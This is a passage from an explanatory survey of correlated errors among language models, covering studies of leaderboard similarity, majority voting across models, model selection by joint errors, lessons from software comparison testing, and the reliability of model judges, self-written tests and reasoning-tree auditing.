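Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, include difficulty as well. Garg had also worked on the 2025 study, and the three went back to the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

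Φ(a·m + d).

Here m is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. After fitting these values, they checked whether pairs of models still deviated from the predictions in the same direction. On both leaderboards, the correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

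Jo and colleagues showed why this may not be a refutation. They trained 40 random forests, which are programs that average many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forests work in nearly the same way, yet when the researchers analysed them on their own, the excess correlation disappeared, because the method had classed every case that the forests got wrong as a hard case. It reappeared as they added other kinds of program. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models alone and then added those of other companies. If all the models in a study share a misconception, this method will attribute the resulting errors to the difficulty of the question.

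They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement without a connection between the models, and the data cannot determine how flexible the description should be. Jo and colleagues leave open whether the HELM models are alike. They conclude that some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models is real, because those models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families more closely than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at.

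The dispute over why models give the same wrong answer doesn't change how much a majority vote gains, but it matters for how to improve the vote. Adding a model of a different origin should help if the cause is that the models are alike, but it won't if the questions are hard for any model.

### Other tasks in 2026

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting the outcomes of 568 questions. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The effective number of votes is the right measure when forecasts are averaged, and three forecasters with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation overstates what the models have in common, though, because two excellent forecasters who both give an event a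 70 percent chance are wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen, even though neither made a mistake.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on picking the better of two responses. On one benchmark, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Six leading models together were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. But the error correlation between a leading model and an open one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. This suggests that mixing strong and weaker models gives more independent errors than mixing strong models from different companies. The experiment did not identify the cause, and on a second benchmark the Gemini models were no more correlated than the open ones.

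*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models in the study were wrong on six of them. The sample was too small to show clearly whether the wrong answers matched more often than expected by chance, given each model's preference for particular answer positions.

### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what a vote among different models achieves. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions that law students and a legal team had written and experts had checked. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, along with several older and smaller ones, and none could search the internet.

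| Who answers | Right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 | 98.4% |

The average is calculated from the 15 published accuracies. The vote did better than 11 of the models and worse than the other four. As with the contest programs, it would therefore have helped only someone who didn't know which models were best.

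Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models' errors were correlated. The 11 weaker models outnumbered the four strong ones, but they would have done little harm if their errors had been independent, because independent models with these same 15 accuracies would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

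The 98.4 percent is almost no evidence that the models collectively know the answers, because 15 people guessing blindly among four options would include at least one correct guess on 98.7 percent of questions. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless take it to mean that the models have this knowledge and that voting cannot extract it. Brown and colleagues' comparison between a perfect selector and a majority vote is more informative, because their maths problems had no short list of options to guess from.

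Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The four strongest models formed one group, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. The researchers infer that similar competence matters more than having the same developer. But their measure includes correct answers, and two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on at least 80 percent of questions. This effect, which CAPA is designed to remove, makes the grouping weak evidence about shared errors.

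### Choosing models by their joint errors

If the models' errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers, then considers the case where the errors are correlated.

Their method starts with the most accurate model and adds one model at a time. At each step it picks the one whose answers reveal the most about the truth, given the answers of the models already chosen. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If errors are equally likely whether the right answer is "true" or "false", the gain from a new model is

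its information about the truth − its overlap with the chosen models' answers + the dependence between its errors and theirs.

The last term has a plus sign because a known pattern of errors can be informative, even though correlated errors usually do harm. Suppose model C is wrong exactly when one of A and B is wrong, but not when both are. Then on any question, either none or two of the three models are wrong. If A and B answer "true" and C answers "false", the truth must be "false", because otherwise only C would be wrong. Someone who knows the pattern can get every question right, while a majority vote would get this one wrong.

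Using such patterns requires questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false questions and put them to 12 models. They used 80 percent of these questions to record which answer was correct for each combination of votes, then used that record to choose answers for the rest. In one run, selecting models by accuracy gave GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, all from OpenAI. Selecting them by joint errors gave GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were less accurate but came from three other developers.

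Choosing models by their joint errors helped only slightly. Five models chosen this way had an average error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for five chosen by accuracy and 16.9 percent for GPT-5-chat alone. On general-knowledge questions, six models had an error rate of 14.1 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for GPT-4.1 alone. Using all 13 available models raised the error rate to 17.1 percent. Thirteen votes can combine in 8,192 ways, and many of these combinations occurred rarely or never in the questions used to build the record.

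Avoiding similar answers without regard to accuracy also works badly. A version of the method without the last term quickly added models that were right only two thirds of the time, and it did worse. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that employers hired the best applicants when each used a recent and accurate model, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

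Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how low the error rate can go. In their model, whether a model fails on a question depends on a hidden score with two parts, one common to all models and one of its own. The model fails if its score falls below a threshold. Let p be the error rate of each model and ρ the correlation between any two hidden scores. With unlimited models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate is still

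Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The result is the many-version limit of Eckhardt and Lee, the share of questions on which more than half of all possible models fail. For models that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, the limit is as follows.

| Correlation of hidden scores | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% |

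The average correlation on the medical questions was 0.55. It was 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. On a set of film reviews the average was 0.9, which leaves almost nothing to gain from combining models. These correlations are larger than those between the failures themselves, so the two kinds are not interchangeable. Real models also differ in accuracy and correlation, so the table is only a rough guide to the size of the effect for a particular team.

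Someone without labelled questions could try the method of Tieman and Markou, which compares how models write. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed two models' responses together. They then removed the part that depends only on which characters the responses use. Models whose responses were less similar by this measure also shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks. The shared-failure score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and nobody has shown that choosing models this way improves a vote.

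### Why the errors match

Defects in the questions are the easiest cause to confirm, because one can read the questions. Manrique and colleagues read their ten hardest questions. Two asked about a government resolution that the models had not received. One depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and models tended to avoid those options. One contained the contradictory phrase "thirty percent (10%)".

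Defects like these can also make better models look more alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two unconnected models that each know 95 percent of the true answers would both be wrong on two or three of the correctly marked questions. On about 18 of the mismarked ones, both would give the true answer and be marked wrong. Two unconnected models that each know half the answers would both be wrong on about 245 correctly marked questions and share a true answer on about five mismarked ones. Most of the stronger pair's joint errors therefore match, even though the models are unconnected.

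Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain why similarity grows with accuracy. This is compatible with Jo and colleagues' finding that difficulty explains much of the overall level of agreement. Neither group checked for errors in the answer keys.

There is fairly good evidence that shared components contribute to shared errors. The regression links having the same base architecture or the same company with more agreement, and the Hugging Face clusters follow model families. But these factors, together with accuracy and size, explain only about a third of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face. Using a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Goel and colleagues found little sign that it helped in models built on Mamba, an alternative to the architecture that most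 language models use. They also found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Shared training data plausibly explains why models from different companies and with different designs agree, since developers use much of the same public text. None of these studies tested this explanation by training models on different data. In their income experiment, Jo and colleagues trained every program on the same records. The random forests still had errors in common beyond those they shared with other kinds of program, so the learning method can matter even when the data are identical. Whether this is also true of language models is unknown.

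Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could pass on errors directly. It would explain a pair like text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, but so would an undisclosed common base model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation out of their results, but a developer could still have trained its model on a competitor's answers.

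## One language model checking another

When language models make the same mistakes, checking one against another becomes less reliable, as does taking a vote. Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they began testing programs by comparing their outputs.

### Testing two programs against each other

Comparison testing, also called back-to-back testing, accepts any output on which two versions agree. According to Knight and Leveson, its supporters argued that separately written programs were unlikely to contain identical faults. Susan Brilliant and Knight collected early uses of the method in another appendix to the 1987 progress report to NASA. Gmeiner and Voges compared two versions of a reactor protection system after finishing all their other checks and found 18 more errors, about 14 percent of the total. The developers of the Airbus A310's flap software skipped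 the separate testing of modules because they considered each version the most demanding test of the other.

The 18 errors show that comparison can find mistakes that other methods miss. But agreement becomes weaker evidence as testing goes on. Each disagreement leads to a correction, so the faults that remain are increasingly those that make both programs give the same wrong output. Saglietti and Ehrenberger had calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that versions disagree more often than they fail identically. Brilliant and Knight accept this assumption for the start of testing. After exhaustive comparison, however, the programs can no longer disagree, but they may still give the same wrong answer.

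Their model calculates how long comparison takes to find a particular fault. Let p be the probability that the fault makes its program fail on a random input. Let a be the probability that it does so visibly, because the other program gives a different output. Let b be the probability that a related fault in the other program shows up alone. Testers see the first disagreement after 1/(a + b) inputs on average. If it comes from the other program's fault, they correct that one, and then need another 1/p inputs to find the first. The expected number of tests is therefore

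1/(a + b) + (b/(a + b)) × (1/p),

compared with 1/p when a reference program supplies the correct outputs.

In two of the 1986 programs, the same mistake about three points on a line caused 231 and 37 failures in a million tests, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. If their wrong outputs matched, the programs would disagree only on the 194 inputs where the first failed alone. Comparison would take about 5,200 tests to expose the first fault and, once that was fixed, another 27,000 to expose the second, only 19 percent more in total than with a reference program. If both programs had failed on exactly the same 37 inputs with matching outputs, comparison would never have found either fault.

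If a fraction r < 1 of a fault's failures match the other program's, detecting the fault by comparing the two programs' outputs takes at most 1/(1 − r) times as many tests as checking against a reference program. This limit is twice as many tests for r = 0.5 and fifty times as many for r = 0.98. Brilliant and Knight conclude that comparison is almost as good as a perfect check unless very nearly all of the failures match.

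In the reconstruction, 18 of the AI agents' 48 programs share a mistake that makes them fail on exactly the same 419 inputs. Two programs picked at random would both contain the mistake in 13.6 percent of cases, and comparing them would not reveal it if their wrong outputs matched. In 47.9 percent of cases only one would contain it, and the comparison would show a disagreement after about 2,400 inputs on average. With a third program, the chance that all of them contain the mistake would fall to 4.7 percent.

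Shimeall and Leveson found in 1988 that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind coincident failures, which raises the question of whether other methods would do better. *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) compared voting with four alternatives: testing, reading the code, automatic analysis of how data flows through it, and checks that programmers built into their programs. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, applied the same five methods to a set of separately written versions. Most of the faults were found by only one method each. The thesis concludes that voting is no substitute for testing, and that voting among untested programs may not improve reliability enough for systems that depend on it. Adding a different kind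 of check may therefore find more faults than repeating the same kind.

### The arithmetic of a dependent checker

If a worker model errs on 10 percent of its tasks and an independent checker misses 10 percent of errors, 1 percent of tasks end in an approved error. If the checker instead shares the misconceptions behind half of the worker's errors, and approves all of those errors, they account for 5 percent of tasks. The checker also misses a tenth of the remaining errors, another 0.5 percent of tasks, so 5.5 percent of tasks end in an approved error.

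If e is the worker's error rate, s the share of its errors that the checker shares, and m the rate at which the checker misses the others, the proportion of tasks with an undetected error is

e × (s + (1 − s)m).

The next table uses e = 0.1 and m = 0.1. The last column is for a majority vote of three checkers. The checkers share the same misconceptions but miss other errors independently, so the majority misses 2.8 percent of those errors.

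| Share of the worker's errors that the checkers share | Errors that one checker lets through | Errors that a majority of three lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.1% |

With no shared errors, the two extra checkers remove nearly three quarters of the undetected errors. They remove only about 7 percent when the checkers share half of the worker's errors. A rule that blocks an answer if any checker rejects it doesn't help with the shared errors either, because every checker accepts them. The rule also blocks more right answers. If each of three checkers independently rejects 5 percent of right answers, together they block 14 percent.

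If the checker accepts every right answer, the same numbers imply that 98.9 percent of the answers approved by an independent checker are right, compared with 90 percent before the check. With a checker that shares half of the errors, 94.2 percent of approved answers are right. A developer who measured this second checker's miss rate on another model's errors and found 10 percent would expect 98.9 percent instead.

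### A model as the judge

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to judge other models' answers to the HELM questions. They counted an answer as right if it matched the judge's own answer, then compared this judged accuracy with the true accuracy. Each judge understated the accuracy of models stronger than itself and overstated the accuracy of weaker ones. For some judges, the overstatement was especially large for models from their own company.

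The reason is that a judge of this kind makes two sorts of mistake. It credits a model with a right answer when both give the same wrong one, and it denies a model credit when only the model is right. So

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (both wrong with the same answer) − (only the model right).

The next table applies this to three invented models and a judge that is right on 80 percent of questions.

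| Share of questions | Weaker model, different company | Weaker model, same company | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 55% | 77% |
| Only the model right | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9% | 13% | 4% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 68% | 81% |

The two weaker models are equally good, but the judge scores the one from its own company four points higher. The judge also shrinks the gap between the best and worst models. The overstatement here requires shared errors. If the first model's errors were independent of the judge's and spread evenly over three wrong options, its judged accuracy would be 51 percent, nine points below its true accuracy.

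Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so choosing a judge from another company may not be enough if its errors resemble those of the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's error separately for each model, using questions with known answers. A single correction would not work for every model, since the table shows the same judge scoring one model four points too high and another nine points too low.

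The experiment is simpler than most actual judging because it uses the judge's own answers as a fixed answer key. A judge that reads a model's reasoning might correct its own wrong answer, or give up a right answer for a persuasive wrong one. The size of the error in the experiment therefore doesn't carry over directly to a judge that reads and grades an essay.

### Panels of judges

A developer who distrusts one judge can average the ratings of several. To measure how correlated such judges' errors are, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was 0.65.

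At that correlation, averaging 20 judges is equivalent to averaging 1.5 independent ones, and the limit for any number of judges is 1.53. Two judges that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average have a correlation of 0.74, which lowers the limit to 1.35. Being from the same company added only 0.02 to two judges' correlation, which is too little to distinguish from zero with 20 models. These limits are not far below the 1.9 independent votes for the six leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

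The 0.65 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Kim and colleagues note that judging a résumé is subjective, and if the human rater was unusually harsh on one applicant, every model would appear to err in the same direction. A second human rating of the same pairs could separate the raters' individual judgments from the models' shared errors.

They also simulated employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview at all, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20 percent is not an error rate. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects may have little chance with the others.

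### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A test consists of an input and the expected output. When the model that wrote a program also writes its tests, the same misreading can affect both the program and the expected outputs, so the program passes. In the launch problem, a model that uses the circle through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them, wrongly decides that (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) don't fit in a circle of radius 2.2. If it writes a test for these points from the same idea, the expected output will also be wrong.

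The checking model can also fail to choose inputs that expose the mistake. The mistake appears only on triangles with an angle above 90 degrees, and a model that doesn't know that the two circles can differ has no reason to try such a triangle. Knight and Leveson gave much the same explanation for why testing rarely found the faults behind coincident failures.

Self-testing can still find slips that conflict with the model's understanding, such as a wrong array index, and it can find crashes without needing an expected output. If it removes mainly slips, a higher proportion of the remaining faults will be shared. Knight and Leveson suggested the same about debugging in 1986.

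Nogueira and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking the correct outputs for their AI-generated inputs from human-written solutions. If the agents misread a task, they could still overlook a case, but their mistake could not make a wrong output count as right.

### Checks that do not rely on a second opinion

A test depends less on the program if its author derives the expected output directly from the specification. For the circle condition, the test can try many possible centres and measure the distance from each to the three points. The centre (2, 0) is at distances 2, 2 and 1 from the points above, so they fit in a circle of radius 2.2. This method needs no formula for the radius. It is too slow for a real-time system but fast enough for testing.

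Running code against tests also produced the largest gain measured in the repeated-sampling experiments. Brown and colleagues reported that the share of software issues solved rose from 15.9 to 56 percent. But many tasks, such as summarising a report or giving legal advice, have no output that a program can test.

Some tests need neither a second program nor a known output. Ammann and Knight point out that if only the relative positions of the points matter, moving or rotating all of them together must leave the answer unchanged. A tester can run one program on both versions of the input and compare the answers. This could expose mistakes in borderline cases, where rounding depends on the coordinates. It would miss the wrong circle, because moving or rotating the points together doesn't change that circle's radius.

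A formal proof covers all inputs instead of a sample. Someone states the requirement in a mathematical language, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, confirms that the code satisfies it. The result does not depend on how plausible the code looks to a model. But if the person or model that writes the formal statement describes the circle through the three points, the proof will be valid and the program will still be wrong. To look for such mistakes, Knight and Leveson describe a method in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. This exposes a misreading in one specification, or an ambiguity that the two writers resolve differently, but not a misreading that both writers share.

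People can measure a judge's errors by labeling some of the answers right or wrong themselves. Suppose the judge grades all the answers from the first weaker model in the judging example, whose true accuracy is 60 percent and whose judged accuracy is 64 percent, and people label 400 of them. They can then correct the judge's score by subtracting the average difference between its marks and their labels, which is four points in this case. If the judge has graded a very large number of questions, the corrected estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.9 percentage points. The 400 labels alone would give 2.4 points, and matching the corrected estimate without a judge would take almost 700 labels. People can use the labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong, but not to find its errors on the unlabeled questions. The method also requires people who know the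 answers, and any mistakes they make carry over into the corrected estimate.

A checker can also examine the steps of an argument instead of counting final answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings into a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each of these points, an auditor model receives the steps the solutions share and the next few steps of each branch. It checks the facts, arithmetic and logic, then chooses a branch. If three solutions contain the same wrong step, the auditor receives that step once, although it may also be told how many solutions support it.

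Yang and colleagues tested this on four question sets and four systems in which small Llama and Qwen models work together. The table gives averages over all sixteen combinations, calculated from their results.

| Way of choosing the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.3% |
| A model judging the solutions | 55.8% |
| Auditing the points where the solutions diverge | 59.5% |

Auditing removed about 7 percent of the vote's failures, while an ordinary model judge did no better than the vote. The gain was larger on questions where the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right. Voting always fails on these, but the auditor got 65 percent of them right on school maths problems and 82 percent on competition problems. The competition figure may rest on very few questions, since the unrounded value, 81.82 percent, matches 9 out of 11.

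The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples in which right and wrong branches competed, so that it would rely less on how much support each branch had. When several branches survive, the auditor may solve the problem itself and pick the matching answer, which adds another attempt at the question. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may leave fewer such mistakes to correct. The auditor can only choose among the reasoning it receives, so if every solution contains the same misreading, it has no competing branch to examine.
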